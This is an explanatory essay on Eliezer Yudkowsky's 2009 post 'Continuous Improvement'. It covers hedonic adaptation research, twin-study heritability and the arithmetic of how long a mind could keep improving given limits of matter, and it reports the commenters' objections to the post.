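# "Continuous Improvement": Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether a good life must keep getting better

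## What the post asks and where it stands in the Fun Theory Sequence

"Continuous Improvement" is an essay that the American writer and artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 11 January 2009. People get used to good fortune, so a new car that thrills its owner in the first week feels ordinary by the end of the year. Yudkowsky asks whether, if technology one day lets people live for thousands of years, their lives could keep improving fast enough to stay ahead of this effect, and how much matter the improvement would use up. The essay belongs to a series on what he calls Fun Theory, the study of what would make a very long or technologically unlimited life worth living.

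### The blog and the sequence

Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants smarter-than-human AI to turn out well for people. In 2008 and early 2009 he wrote on Overcoming Bias alongside Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and he published a new post on most days that winter. LessWrong, the community site he started in 2009, now hosts those essays. He and Hanson spent the late autumn of 2008 debating how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. As that debate wound down, Yudkowsky turned to what people would do with a future that had gone well.

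Yudkowsky opened the series on 17 December 2008 with "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun". By LessWrong's dates, he posted a guide to the whole sequence on 25 January 2009 and a condensed list of advice, "31 Laws of Fun", the next day. The essays in between cover topics such as hard work, bodily experience, dangerous temptations, artificial romantic partners and whether the mere presence of benevolent superior beings would spoil human life.

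The guide, which the volunteer editors of LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page quote at length, explains the purposes of the sequence. The first is to answer a charge, made by George Orwell and others, that nobody can describe a utopia that a reader would want to live in. Orwell thought that the usual Christian heaven "would attract nobody", and that writers who tried to picture it fell back on gold, precious stones and hymns. Yudkowsky accepts this as a fair observation about books, but he worries about its effect. People who cannot imagine a future worth having may stop working for one, and critics use the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive argument against longer lifespans, against cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and sometimes against the whole Enlightenment hope of progress.

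He also meant the sequence as a reply to theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. Defenders of God often argue that a world with evil leaves room for freedom, personal responsibility and self-reliance. Yudkowsky agrees that these are real goods, but he thinks a benevolent designer who cared about self-reliance could have made a much better world. One reader of the guide pointed out that if someone worked out Fun Theory in full and found that ours was the best of all possible worlds, that would be evidence for God.

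The remaining purpose is to show that a life worth living has many components, including pleasure, challenge, love, learning and company, so anyone who maximises only one will leave out most of what people care about. Yudkowsky treats this as part of the complexity of value, a thesis he also applies to the goals of AI systems.

"Continuous Improvement" mainly serves the first of these aims. It addresses a version of the boredom objection that a longer list of hobbies cannot answer. Even a person with an unlimited supply of good things might stop enjoying them, just from having had good things for so long.

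### What the earlier posts supply

Yudkowsky (2002) had already asked, in *Singularity Fun Theory*, whether each further step of fun would require exponentially more computation. He was optimistic then, because the passage from apes to humans suggested to him that the range of enjoyable problems grows much faster than intelligence does, though he admitted that he had no mathematics to prove it. That essay deals with how much fun is available. In 2009 he added the question of how much more fun a person would need each year.

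The idea of adaptation was in the sequence from the start. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky summarizes the opening post as advice to picture an ordinary day for someone who has lived in utopia for a while, rather than the moment when they first hear the good news. A tired peasant will be overjoyed to learn that he need never work again, but he may not be two months later.

Yudkowsky's account of how fun relates to the size of a mind comes from *Complex Novelty*, which he posted on 20 December. It starts with a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software, has edited himself to find carving table legs enthralling, and has carved 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because the character learns nothing new from the latest one. He argues that learning is fun but uses fun up. For example, someone who learns what parity is from their first Rubik's Cube cannot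 learn it again from a second.

The way out is to become smarter, since a larger mind can take on problems that a smaller one could not understand. Two claims from that essay matter later. First, available fun increases more than proportionally with brain size. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky thinks humans can have far more than four times the fun. Second, a mind that keeps collecting experiences must keep growing to make sense of them, which sets a minimum speed of improvement independent of boredom.

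"Continuous Improvement" draws on *Complex Novelty* more than on anything else in the series, and LessWrong's *The Fun Theory Sequence* page, which is arranged by topic rather than date, lists the two next to each other. The last essay published before "Continuous Improvement" was *Serious Stories*, on 8 January, with only a page of quotations in between. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky asks whether a world without pain would be worth reading about, and so whether it would be worth living in. He quotes Orwell's remark that people can describe happiness only by contrast. Dickens could make a poor family happy over a roast goose because the reader knows how they usually ate.

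Yudkowsky then wonders whether one could redesign people to find every goose as delightful as the last, and guesses that one could. But he thinks this comes "perilously close to deleting Boredom", which he ranks alongside sympathy as something a human mind must keep. In "Continuous Improvement" he repeats the worry in almost the same words, then considers improving everything around the mind while leaving the mind as it is. He had also argued a few days earlier, in "Changing Emotions" (5 January), that anyone planning a better world should see what changes to the surroundings can do before thinking about changing minds.

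### The argument in outline

The hedonic treadmill is the hypothesis that people adapt to both good and bad changes and drift back towards their earlier level of happiness. The concept goes back to Brickman and Campbell in 1971, according to *The hedonic treadmill dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The level a person returns to is their hedonic set point, which is partly inherited.

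A hedon is an imaginary unit of pleasure, which Yudkowsky uses to express pleasure as a number and ask how large that number could get. Eudaimonia, a word from Greek philosophy, means a life that goes well as a whole, and a person could have any amount of pleasure without it. A transhuman is someone with a body, mind or lifespan that technology has extended well beyond the present human range.

With these in hand the argument runs as follows.

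1. People adapt to improvements. Yudkowsky thinks evolution explains why: an animal that rests content with what it has will usually leave fewer offspring than one that wants more, so emotions push towards the next achievable goal and fade once the animal reaches it.
2. Deleting this tendency looks risky. Part of what makes a good event feel good may be the comparison with worse ones, and a mind that never tired of anything might have lost its capacity for boredom.
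3. So the planner should first leave minds alone and improve their surroundings. The hope is that a transhuman could reach each new level of happiness before the previous one had gone stale.
4. That raises the question of how fast life must improve. A person might be satisfied with a fixed amount of improvement each year, or might need a fixed percentage, in which case every year's gain has to be bigger than the one before.
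5. It also raises the question of how much value a given amount of matter can hold. Hanson had told Yudkowsky that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. If something similar holds for enjoyment, matter is no obstacle. If each hedon needs its own neuron, matter is a severe one.
6. The two answers together fix the longest life worth living. If a mind can get by on growing by a constant amount, it can last until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology. If it has to grow by a percentage, Yudkowsky's sums give it a span more like thousands of years.

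The limit on lifespan follows only if every step of the argument holds. If engineers could remove adaptation without harm, nobody would need constant improvement to stay happy, although fitting in ever more memories would still be a problem. Yudkowsky says "we have got it made" if a larger number written into a digital pleasure centre really does feel proportionally better.

The outline is also vague about what has to keep rising. Yudkowsky begins with pleasure, measured in hedons, but by the middle of the essay he is asking how fast "fun, or pleasure, or value" can grow, as if they were interchangeable. Elsewhere in the sequence he insists that a good life can't be reduced to one quantity. A single number simplifies the arithmetic, but it is hard to say what it would measure in a life with many components, some of which might level off while others improved.

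### What Yudkowsky does and does not commit himself to

Yudkowsky spends "Continuous Improvement" asking questions and working out what would follow from various answers, and he advocates very little. The eighth of the "31 Laws", his later summary, cites the essay and states flatly that any individual's life should get better and better over time, but the essay itself contains no such rule.

Yudkowsky writes that he is "not entirely sure we can get away with" deleting the treadmill. He introduces each assumption behind the short lifespans with "suppose". Halfway through the post, he calls his own questions in some sense unfair, because he does not know what it takes to turn a structure of bits into an experience. *[SEQ RERUN] Continuous Improvement*, from a later rereading of the series, includes a summary by readers which says that minds would last mere millennia *if* a good life required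 exponentially more resources.

Yudkowsky also doesn't reach a verdict on endless growth. He would like "emortality", a word he credits to Egan, which means never dying rather than dying after a very long time. He says known physics forbids it on several grounds, but he has a little hope that known physics is wrong in a way that would allow it.

Yudkowsky then considers a more modest attitude. He cannot imagine a galaxy-sized version of himself, but he wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow. He asks whether it might be enough for his present self to fulfill every goal it can imagine, and for his self a century later to do the same, even if some remote successor eventually runs out of universe. He does not answer the question.

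Yudkowsky is firm on only one point, which he makes in the last lines. Some twin studies suggest that genes account for most of the differences in happiness between people. If that means improving people's surroundings never has much lasting effect, he would drop his usual preference for changing the environment first and delete the inherited set point "without a qualm."

The possibility of a fixed happiness set point appears as an afterthought, but it matters more than that suggests because the plan of outrunning adaptation assumes that better surroundings can raise happiness and keep it raised. If everyone returns to a fixed set point regardless, the plan fails and changing minds is the only option left. Yudkowsky therefore ends by permitting, for one part of human psychology, the kind of alteration he began by treating as dangerous.

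### The complaint of "premature optimization"

One early commenter dismissed the essay as "premature optimization", a programmers' phrase for polishing a program's details before knowing whether they matter, and asked whether Yudkowsky ever tested such ideas in practice. Another, ShardPhoenix, said the phrase described the entire series, and wrote that Yudkowsky was working on the hundredth floor of a house of cards with no clear idea of what the fifth should look like.

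Someone answered that architects do plan the upper floors early, because they determine what the lower ones have to carry. But most of the replies were about motivation, arguing that people work worse for a future they cannot picture and that many will give up without some hope. One commenter imagined a person who turns down life extension because they expect infinite good in heaven and only a mediocre life on earth, and asked what anyone could say to that person other than something like this series.

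ShardPhoenix was unmoved and maintained that a person who believes things because they sound nice has already given up on rationality. A commenter called Marcello replied that humanity does not divide so neatly into the rational and the rest, and that even Newton had been a religious fundamentalist. Marcello considered speculation that keeps people going legitimate as long as the speculator keeps track of what he knows and what he is guessing, and invited ShardPhoenix to point to any place where Yudkowsky had claimed too much.

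ShardPhoenix partly conceded the point about motivation but maintained the main argument, that it is easy to describe futures much better than the present without working out how brains will represent hedons in the year 12000, and that anyone who already doubts the whole project will find such talk crazy.

That last objection is a good one. The guide's argument from motivation supports having *some* attractive picture of the future. It gives much weaker support to this essay, where a reader looking for encouragement learns that a life of steady percentage gains might have to stop after a few tens of thousands of years.

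The remark about architects holds up better. Towards the end of the essay, Yudkowsky suggests that if new people only divide up a finite pool of resources, there may be reason to create fewer of them and to care more about those already alive. A civilisation would have to make that choice long before anyone came near the limits in question.

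## Why people get used to good things, and whether to change that

Yudkowsky attributes the hedonic treadmill to evolution, which favours animals that keep wanting more. In terms of reproduction, no animal ever has enough food or children, and it can only pursue goals in the future because it can't change the past. So the pleasure of a success fades once the animal has learned from it. He allows an exception when every available move is riskier than staying put, but he thinks this is rare.

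The story is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the old pleasure has to fade. An animal could stay delighted with its last meal and still expect the next one to delight it even more. It would keep hunting, and it would be happier.

### Happiness as a measuring instrument

The economists Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, propose that people get used to good things because their brains are limited. They imagine a hunter-gatherer deciding where to look for fruit. She chooses the plan she expects to make her happiest, and her happiness then depends on how much fruit she brings home. Her happiness has a floor and a ceiling because her brain is finite, and she can't tell two plans apart if the happiness she expects from them differs by less than some small amount.

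Rayo and Becker then ask which way of turning fruit into happiness would lead her to the best choices. If happiness had no ceiling, each extra fruit could feel so good that even tiny differences between plans would be obvious. With a ceiling, happiness spread over every possible harvest would rise very little with each fruit, and she would confuse good plans with mediocre ones. The best design instead makes her as happy as she can be if the harvest reaches a threshold, and as unhappy as she can be if it falls short. As she gets better at telling plans apart, the best threshold approaches the harvest she should expect from the best available plan.

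In Rayo and Becker's simplest example of adaptation to changing conditions, a person's luck drifts up and down at random, so the best forecast of today's harvest is yesterday's. That forecast becomes her threshold for happiness (ŷₜ = yₜ₋₁, where y is the harvest and t the day), and she is happy today only if she does at least as well as yesterday. A fixed threshold would stop being useful once her fortunes moved far from it, because every plan would feel equally wonderful or equally hopeless. Because the threshold moves, her average happiness stays the same however rich she gets.

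This creates a problem for Yudkowsky's plan of outrunning adaptation, because a good forecast accounts for trends. Rayo and Becker discuss a tax policy that makes people's incomes rise over their lives. If people compare their income with a fixed average of past income, the policy might make them happier in the long term. If they compare it with what they expect, they will anticipate the increase and the benefit disappears. A transhuman who knows that next year will be 2% better is in the same position. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued similarly, without the model, that people get used to growth, then to growth in the growth rate, and so on. If that is right, no steady rate of improvement is fast enough to outrun adaptation.

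Surprise might still make people happier after they have gotten used to good things. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, gave people a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Their moment-to-moment happiness followed their errors in predicting how likely a reward was, which they needed for learning, and not the parts of the reward that taught them nothing. These were small mood changes in a laboratory, but they fit better with Yudkowsky's earlier claim that fun comes from learning than with a plan to deliver ever larger pleasures.

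### What discontent is good for

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested the value of discontent with simulated learners. Each learner moved around a grid of 49 squares and learned by trial and error which moves brought rewards. Food in one corner was worth 1, a few poisoned squares were worth −1, and the other squares were worth 0. Some learners responded only to these rewards. Others responded to the difference between a reward and either what they had come to expect, which is a form of habituation, or a fixed aspiration level. The researchers treated the resulting signal as a rough stand-in for happiness.

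Over 2,500 steps, learners with only an aspiration level collected an average of 2,097 units of reward, compared with 1,322 for those that responded to the reward alone. A high aspiration helps because it makes learners explore. If the aspiration is 0.9, an empty square counts as a loss of 0.9, so the learner soon prefers squares it has not tried. If it is −0.1, every empty square counts as a small gain, and the learner, much like Yudkowsky's contented organism, will most likely never find the food.

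Habituation did less. Learners with habituation alone collected 1,447 units, hardly more than those that responded only to the reward, given how much the runs varied. Habituation helped more when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Learners that responded only to the reward then collected 840 units, those with habituation 1,483, those with an aspiration 2,669 and those with both 2,846. So in these simulations most of the benefit came from wanting more than one has. Getting used to things was a useful addition, especially where rewards were sparse or moved around. This work and Rayo and Becker's show only that it could have been an advantage for happiness to work this way, not that human happiness actually evolved like this.

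### Lottery winners and accident victims

For evidence that people adapt, Yudkowsky relies on what he calls the "famous pilot studies" of lottery winners and people with spinal injuries. The classic study, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978) by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners had won between a month and a year and a half earlier, and the accidents had happened between a month and a year earlier. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96.

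Yudkowsky says that accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than controls, and that they had still adjusted much more than they expected. The number is right, and Diener, Lucas and Scollon calculated the same figure from the original data in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006). But they point out that most psychologists would call this a large effect. If happiness follows a bell curve, the average accident victim was less happy than about 77% of the controls. The original study also can't show that the victims adjusted more than they expected, because nobody asked them before their accidents how happy they were or how well they expected to cope.

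The result for the winners is weak for a different reason, the small sample. With 22 people in each group, the real difference would have to be at least about 0.85 standard deviations for the study to have a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant one. If winning made people moderately happier, the study would probably have missed it.

Later researchers followed thousands of people from before an event until years after it. Diener and colleagues review this work and conclude that people do adapt, but not inevitably. In a 17-year German survey, 24% of people's life satisfaction changed significantly between the first five years and the last five, and 9% changed by about two standard deviations or more. Widows and widowers took about eight years to regain most of their life satisfaction, and never quite regained all of it. People who became fully disabled fell 1.2 standard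 deviations below their earlier level and showed very little sign of adapting over the next seven years or so.

People seem to adapt more fully to good events. On average, Germans who married were happier for a short time and then returned to their previous level. But those who reacted most positively to marriage tended to stay above their baseline for years, while others stayed below theirs.

Diener and colleagues also report that a country's level of wealth strongly predicts its well-being, while studies of changes in wealth give inconsistent results. If people responded only to change, a country's wealth would stop affecting its happiness once people got used to it. This is some evidence against the view that a good life has to keep improving to feel good, although rich and poor countries differ in many other ways.

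The best evidence on money comes from Sweden, where Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed lottery players in 2016. The Swedish Institute for Social Research reports that 3,334 people answered, of whom just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor. Because chance decides who wins, the researchers could estimate the effect of the money itself. People who had won large sums were more satisfied with their lives even ten years later. They also said they were slightly happier, but that difference was not statistically significant. According to Stockholm University's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?*, an unmarried person would have to win several million to become as happy as a married one, though the comparison doesn't show that marriage makes people happy.

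Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, combined 188 publications covering 65,911 people. They also found that life events generally had stronger and more consistent effects on how people judged their lives than on how they felt. An Australian study of about 14,000 adults over 16 years supports the treadmill more strongly. Its researchers report on Medical Xpress (2020) that the effects of both good and bad events usually disappeared within three to four years, and that positive emotion was fairly stable in adulthood.

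Yudkowsky's account of how people get used to good things holds up better for pleasant feelings, which he counts in hedons, than for people's judgement of their lives as a whole, which is closer to eudaimonia. A person could get used to the feeling of a better life and still have good reason to prefer it.

Adaptation also happens across generations. An essay on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, argues that people find the technology they grow up with normal, so a 23rd-century starship would thrill a visitor from today much more than it would thrill its crew. The essay does not conclude that progress is worthless. Ancient Pompeians would have liked cleaner streets, but the filth did not depress them as it would depress a modern visitor.

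### What the twin studies show

Yudkowsky is willing to alter minds because of twin studies that, by his account, attribute up to 80% of the variance in happiness to genes, or at least to something identical twins share even in different environments. The figure seems to come from a 1996 study of Minnesota twins by David Lykken and Auke Tellegen. They found that genes accounted for about half of the differences in well-being measured at one time. They estimated that genes accounted for 80% of the differences in the stable part of well-being, what remains after temporary ups and downs are averaged out. A 2015 meta-analysis by Meike Bartels, covering more than 50,000 people, put the heritability of well-being at 36% and that of life satisfaction at 32%.

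Even a heritability of 80% would not show that happiness is fixed. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people goes with genetic differences, given the environments those people have. It doesn't measure how much a new environment could change everyone's happiness. Height is highly heritable, but average height rose a lot in many countries during the twentieth century as children ate better and had fewer diseases. Similarly, a drug that added one point to everyone's happiness would not change the heritability of happiness.

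The twin studies may also overstate what genes do directly. The philosopher Clifford Sosis argues that identical twins who grow up apart often live in similar surroundings, and that people may treat them alike because they look alike. The twins could then be similarly happy even if no genes affected happiness directly.

Yudkowsky's condition for deleting the set point is that better surroundings never do much for happiness, which is probably false. The disability and country studies suggest that surroundings have lasting effects, and today's environments are a poor guide to what a technologically advanced civilisation could build. There might be other reasons to delete it, such as helping people born with a low set point.

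### Treadmill, set point and boredom

Yudkowsky hesitates to delete the treadmill but is so ready to delete the set point, which is odd because the set point is just the level that the treadmill returns people to. If deleting the set point means that people no longer drift back to it, this is the same as deleting the treadmill, and the essay's last line overrides the caution at its start. If it means raising the baseline and leaving the drift alone, the original worries mostly go away. Yudkowsky doesn't say which he means, though his complaint is about drifting back.

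One of those worries was that removing adaptation comes close to removing boredom. A commenter on the post disagreed, saying that boredom is getting tired of a book you read every day, while habituation is getting a new book every day and no longer being excited about it. The distinction seems right to me, though nobody knows how far the two tendencies rely on the same brain mechanisms. Someone without habituation could enjoy every new book as much as the first and still refuse to read the same one forever.

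The same commenter thought that habituation is sometimes wrong in itself, because some losses deserve lasting grief.

Yudkowsky also worried that good events may be good partly by comparison with worse ones. This worry is harder to dismiss, but contrast can also reduce pleasure. In the 1978 study, the lottery winners took significantly less pleasure than the controls in everyday events. Brickman and his co-authors had predicted this because ordinary pleasures would seem dull next to the memory of winning. Very good events might therefore make the rest of the week worse.

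Another commenter objected to deleting the set point at all. They said their low baseline was part of who they were and drove them to create and to think of interesting things to do, but that Yudkowsky was welcome to delete his own. This may well be true of the commenter, and it is a good argument against changing people without their consent. It seems doubtful as a general rule, though, because Diener and colleagues cite evidence that positive moods make people more likely to explore and take on new goals.

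David Pearce, a British transhumanist philosopher, proposes using genetic engineering to raise people's baseline happiness while keeping their ups and downs, which would avoid much of this dispute. A bad day would still feel worse than a good one, but both would feel better than they do now. People could still compare events, get bored and learn from mistakes. Pearce distinguishes this from wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, which would give people constant bliss and little reason to do anything.

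The two formal models help to show what this would require. In Rayo and Becker's model, adding the same amount to every level of happiness changes none of the hunter-gatherer's choices, because she only compares one plan with another. In Dubey and colleagues' simulations, however, the learner that was content with empty squares had in effect received a small bonus on every square, and it stopped looking for food because it still expected untried squares to be worth nothing. If the designer had raised those initial expectations by the same amount, the learner would have explored exactly as before. Pearce's engineers would similarly have to raise people's expectations of unfamiliar things by as much as they raised people's enjoyment of familiar ones.

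Human brains are much more complicated than these learners, and nobody has shown that a large increase in baseline happiness would leave motivation intact. Still, people's set points already differ widely, and many cheerful people are busy and curious. If the proposal worked, a person could be much happier without needing each year to be better than the last. They would still run out of new things to learn and need somewhere to store their memories.

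## How long improvement could last: the arithmetic of growth and matter

Yudkowsky asks how long steady improvement could last, assuming that people keep getting used to things and that such improvement can make up for it. He starts with the crudest kind, a bigger dose of the same pleasure.

### Bigger doses and bigger numbers

Yudkowsky assumes that an orgasm releases an extra microgram of neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between brain cells), and that these are as dense as water. A ball of matter that dense collapses into a black hole at around 10⁸ times the mass of the sun, which is about 10⁴⁷ times the original dose. If the dose grows by 10% a year, it reaches that mass in about 1,135 years. He made up the inputs and apologises for the calculation, but better inputs would hardly change the answer, since a limit a thousand times higher would add only 72 years.

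A digital brain could store the intensity of its pleasure as a number instead. The standard 64-bit floating-point format works like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, 11 for an exponent and 52 for the digits. The largest number it can hold is about 10³⁰⁸. If the brain's pleasure started at one hedon and grew by 10% a year, it would reach that limit after about 7,450 years, and the brain could then switch to a longer format.

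The trouble starts much earlier, because 52 bits give only about 16 digits of precision. After about 385 years, the stored number would be so large that adding one of the original hedons would not change it. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could feel hedons that don't change the bits, when the pleasure consists only of those bits.

He also says that, starting from 1 hedon, flipping a single bit can make a life 10¹⁵⁴ times happier. This works from 2 hedons but not from exactly 1. The format stores each exponent with 1,023 added, so the stored exponent of 2.0 is 10000000000. Flipping the second bit of that exponent multiplies the number by 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴. The stored exponent of 1.0 is 01111111111. Its only 0 is the first bit, and flipping that bit produces the format's code for infinity. Elsewhere in the post, Yudkowsky jokes about a bit flip that makes someone infinitely happy, which is what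 this flip would do.

It is hard to believe that either flip would make anybody happier. If an engineer multiplied every pleasure and pain in a mind by ten, the mind would still rank everything in the same order and make the same choices, so the engineer might only have changed the units. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) raise a related problem in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* They think value has meaning only in comparisons between outcomes, and very large floating-point numbers round away small differences that a comparison may need. But nobody knows what makes a physical process feel good, and Yudkowsky leaves the question open. The rest of his calculation covers the case where more pleasure needs a bigger brain.

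### Why the gains might have to be percentages

According to Weber's law, the smallest change people can notice in a stimulus is a fixed fraction of its current strength. Someone who can only just tell 100 grams from 102 would need about 20 extra grams to notice a change in a kilogram. If pleasures work the same way, a gain of fixed size will eventually be too small to notice, and people will want their pleasures to grow by a percentage instead.

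However, Weber's law is about the stimulus rather than the feeling. Gustav Fechner, who gave the law its mathematical form, inferred that sensation rises with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each extra 2% of weight adds the same amount to the feeling of heaviness. On this view, the cause of a pleasure must grow exponentially for the pleasure to keep growing by a fixed amount. So if a hedon is a unit of felt pleasure, Weber's law gives people little reason to demand 2% more hedons every year. Many psychologists now prefer S. S. Stevens's later rule that sensation rises as a power of the stimulus. Under that rule, even the cause need not grow exponentially to produce equal steps in feeling.

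One commenter found a way to exploit the law. If people can't notice small changes, someone could turn their pleasures down very slowly, then turn them up again in one delightful jump. Repeating this cycle would feel like constant improvement even though nothing had improved, and it could go on forever without using more resources.

Yudkowsky's other reason for exponential growth is that larger brains would, he suggests, lay down larger memories. If a year's memories take up a fixed fraction of the brain that forms them, the brain has to grow by that fraction every year. He thinks more efficient storage would slow this growth but not stop it. This seems plausible for a mind that wants to keep everything in full detail. A mind that forgets, or that stores about as much each year however large it gets, would not need to grow exponentially. Another commenter thought his memory was so bad that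 he could be satisfied with ups and downs that never got larger.

### The formula

Let value be proportional to the size of a mind raised to some power p, and suppose value must rise by a fraction g each year. Size must then grow by a factor of (1 + g)^(1/p) a year, and the number of years available is

T = p × ln(final size ÷ starting size) ÷ ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Yudkowsky supposes that value grows as the cube of brain size and that people demand 2% more each year, so p = 3 and g = 0.02. Each tenfold increase in size then takes about 349 years, which he rounds to 350. He puts the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰. That allows 80 tenfold increases, or about 28,000 years.

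But 80 tenfold increases take a mind from one atom to the whole universe, and a human brain starts much larger than one atom. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, puts the human body at 10²⁸ atoms. The brain is about a fiftieth of the body by weight, so it has roughly 10²⁶ atoms. That leaves 54 tenfold increases, which reduces the total to about 19,000 years.

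The table adds two smaller stocks of matter, using estimates from Hanson (2009), in *Limits To Growth*.

| Matter available | Atoms | Years from one atom | Years from a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | 10⁵⁷ | 19,900 | 10,800 |
| Our galaxy | 10⁷⁰ | 24,400 | 15,300 |
| Observable universe | 10⁸⁰ | 27,900 | 18,800 |

Because of the speed of light, the mind couldn't keep growing for even 15,300 years. By then it would need every atom in the galaxy, and Sandberg and Manheim estimate that reaching the far side would take at least 60,000 years. The difficulties would begin earlier, after about 10,800 years, when the mind had used up the solar system. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so a mind spread over several stars would need years to send a signal from one end to the other, and it's hard to see how it could enjoy an improvement every year as a single person.

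How long improvement could last depends much more on the assumptions about value than on the amount of matter. Ten times as much matter adds only 350 years. Halving the required improvement from 2% to 1% a year roughly doubles the lifespan, to 37,000 years for a brain that can grow to use all the matter in the universe. If each hedon needs its own neuron, as Yudkowsky also supposes at one point, then p = 1 and the same brain has only about 6,300 years at 2%.

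### When steady growth is enough

People could keep improving without growing exponentially in size in two cases. If they are content to improve by a fixed amount each year and value is proportional to size, they can add the same amount of brain each year. They can also do this if they insist on improving by a fixed percentage but value is *exponential* in size. For example, if each extra bit doubled a mind's value, adding one bit every 35 years would improve it by 2% a year.

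A lot depends on how quickly fun grows with brain size. In "Complex Novelty", Yudkowsky argues that the number of problems a mind of N bits can represent grows as 2^N, but that the number of enjoyable ones grows more slowly, because most problems are too easy or too hard and many of the rest teach the same lesson. In "Continuous Improvement", he says he doesn't think the supply of insights or novel problems grows faster than exponentially. An exponential is roughly his upper limit, so the cube is a deliberately low guess.

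His evidence doesn't settle where the truth lies between them. A human brain is four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the cube rule would give humans 64 times as much fun. That fits his claim that humans have far more than four times as much, but a thousand times as much would fit it too, and nobody knows how to measure fun that accurately. Human and chimpanzee brains also differ in design.

Yudkowsky seemed much less worried in the earlier essay. He wrote that even if fun grew only as N², there would be "way more fun than you can handle". But he was asking whether a mind of a given size would run out of things to do before it was ready to grow, and N² is enough to prevent that. A mind that demands 2% more every year could keep improving for only 12,600 years under N², compared with 19,000 under the cube rule.

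Steady growth would also leave room for children. If each person has one child, or each couple has two, every generation is the same size, and since nobody dies the population rises in a straight line. If each mind also grows in a straight line, the total amount of mind grows as the square of time. Yudkowsky thinks there would be enough matter for this, because a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light fills a volume that grows as the cube of time.

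A commenter objected that the right measure is surface area, not volume. According to general relativity as physicists now understand it, a sphere's surface area limits how much information fits inside, and packing in more eventually creates a black hole. Surface area grows only as the square of time. Yudkowsky's plan requires no more than that, so it still works, but with no margin for error.

In practice the surface limit is a very long way off. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the galaxy's ordinary matter could store about 10⁶⁷ bits at one bit per atom. The Bekenstein bound, a related limit that depends on energy as well as size, allows 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits. A mind improving by 2% a year under the cube rule would take almost 14,000 years to get from the first figure to the second.

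The bigger threat to the plan is that people might not stick to one child each. Hanson expects genes that favour large families to spread until population growth is exponential again and most people live at subsistence level. *staving off cosmic malthus* (2009), a blog post replying to him, suggests that culture might keep changing too fast for genes to catch up.

### How much value can an atom hold?

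All these lifespans assume that value needs matter, which Hanson had seemed to deny. He had argued that people could easily help the distant future by investing. Growth of 2% a year for 12,000 years multiplies wealth by 10¹⁰³, or by a googol (10¹⁰⁰) after allowing for only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the money arrives, as the original passage does. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* reproduces that passage. Yudkowsky objected that the observable universe doesn't contain a googol atoms, and Hanson replied, "I know of no law limiting economic value per atom."

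Yudkowsky considers a case that might support him. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer, and the Busy Beaver machine for a given number of internal states is the one that runs longest before stopping. A list of the first 10,000 Busy Beavers would fit on a small memory card. In principle, it would tell a mathematician whether any machine with up to 10,000 states ever stops, since a machine that outlasts the Busy Beaver of its size runs forever. Yudkowsky says he could understand a mathematician who valued the card above the rest of the observable universe, but he doubts that anyone could get much fun out of it without unlimited computing power.

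One commenter thought the card was worth almost nothing. To use it, the mathematician has to run a machine for as long as the Busy Beaver runs, and the commenter guessed that a computer the size of the observable universe could do this for about seven states. Even that looks too high, because *Complex Novelty* gives 47,176,870 steps as the believed figure for five states and at least 10²⁸⁷⁹ for six, which is already far too many to run one by one. The commenter would rather have a longer list that recorded whether each machine stops.

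Hanson argued eight months after Yudkowsky's post that growth could not last. If the world economy kept doubling every 15 years, it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. The galaxy has 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, or one person living 10¹⁴⁰ times better. Hanson thinks the first is physically impossible and the second is more than humans could enjoy.

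To show how good such a life would have to be, Hanson imagines someone at subsistence level whose satisfaction rises with the square root of her standard of living. She could have today's average standard of living, which is 20 times higher, for certain. That would multiply her satisfaction by about 4.5, and the fantastic life would multiply it by 10⁷⁰. So she should prefer, over the certain improvement, a gamble in which she rolls 69 ten-sided dice and gets the fantastic life only if every die comes up 1. Hanson can't think of any experience worth that gamble.

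This result depends heavily on the square root. If her satisfaction rose with the logarithm of her standard of living, as in Fechner's account of sensation, the fantastic life would be only about 108 times as big an improvement as the sure thing, and she would refuse the gamble at odds much worse than 1 in 108. Living standards could then grow by an astronomical factor while satisfaction grew far less.

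The economist Bryan Caplan, whose Econlib post (2009) had prompted Hanson's calculation, thought that virtual reality would solve the problem. He argued that economics is about value, not matter, so if people accept virtual goods in place of real ones, a shortage of atoms need not stop them from having whatever they want. Several readers pointed out that simulations run on computers, which are made of atoms. In a second Econlib post (2009), Caplan answered Hanson's numbers by imagining the only person in the universe, who is a god inside a simulation where whatever he thinks happens. Caplan asked why we shouldn't call this person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours.

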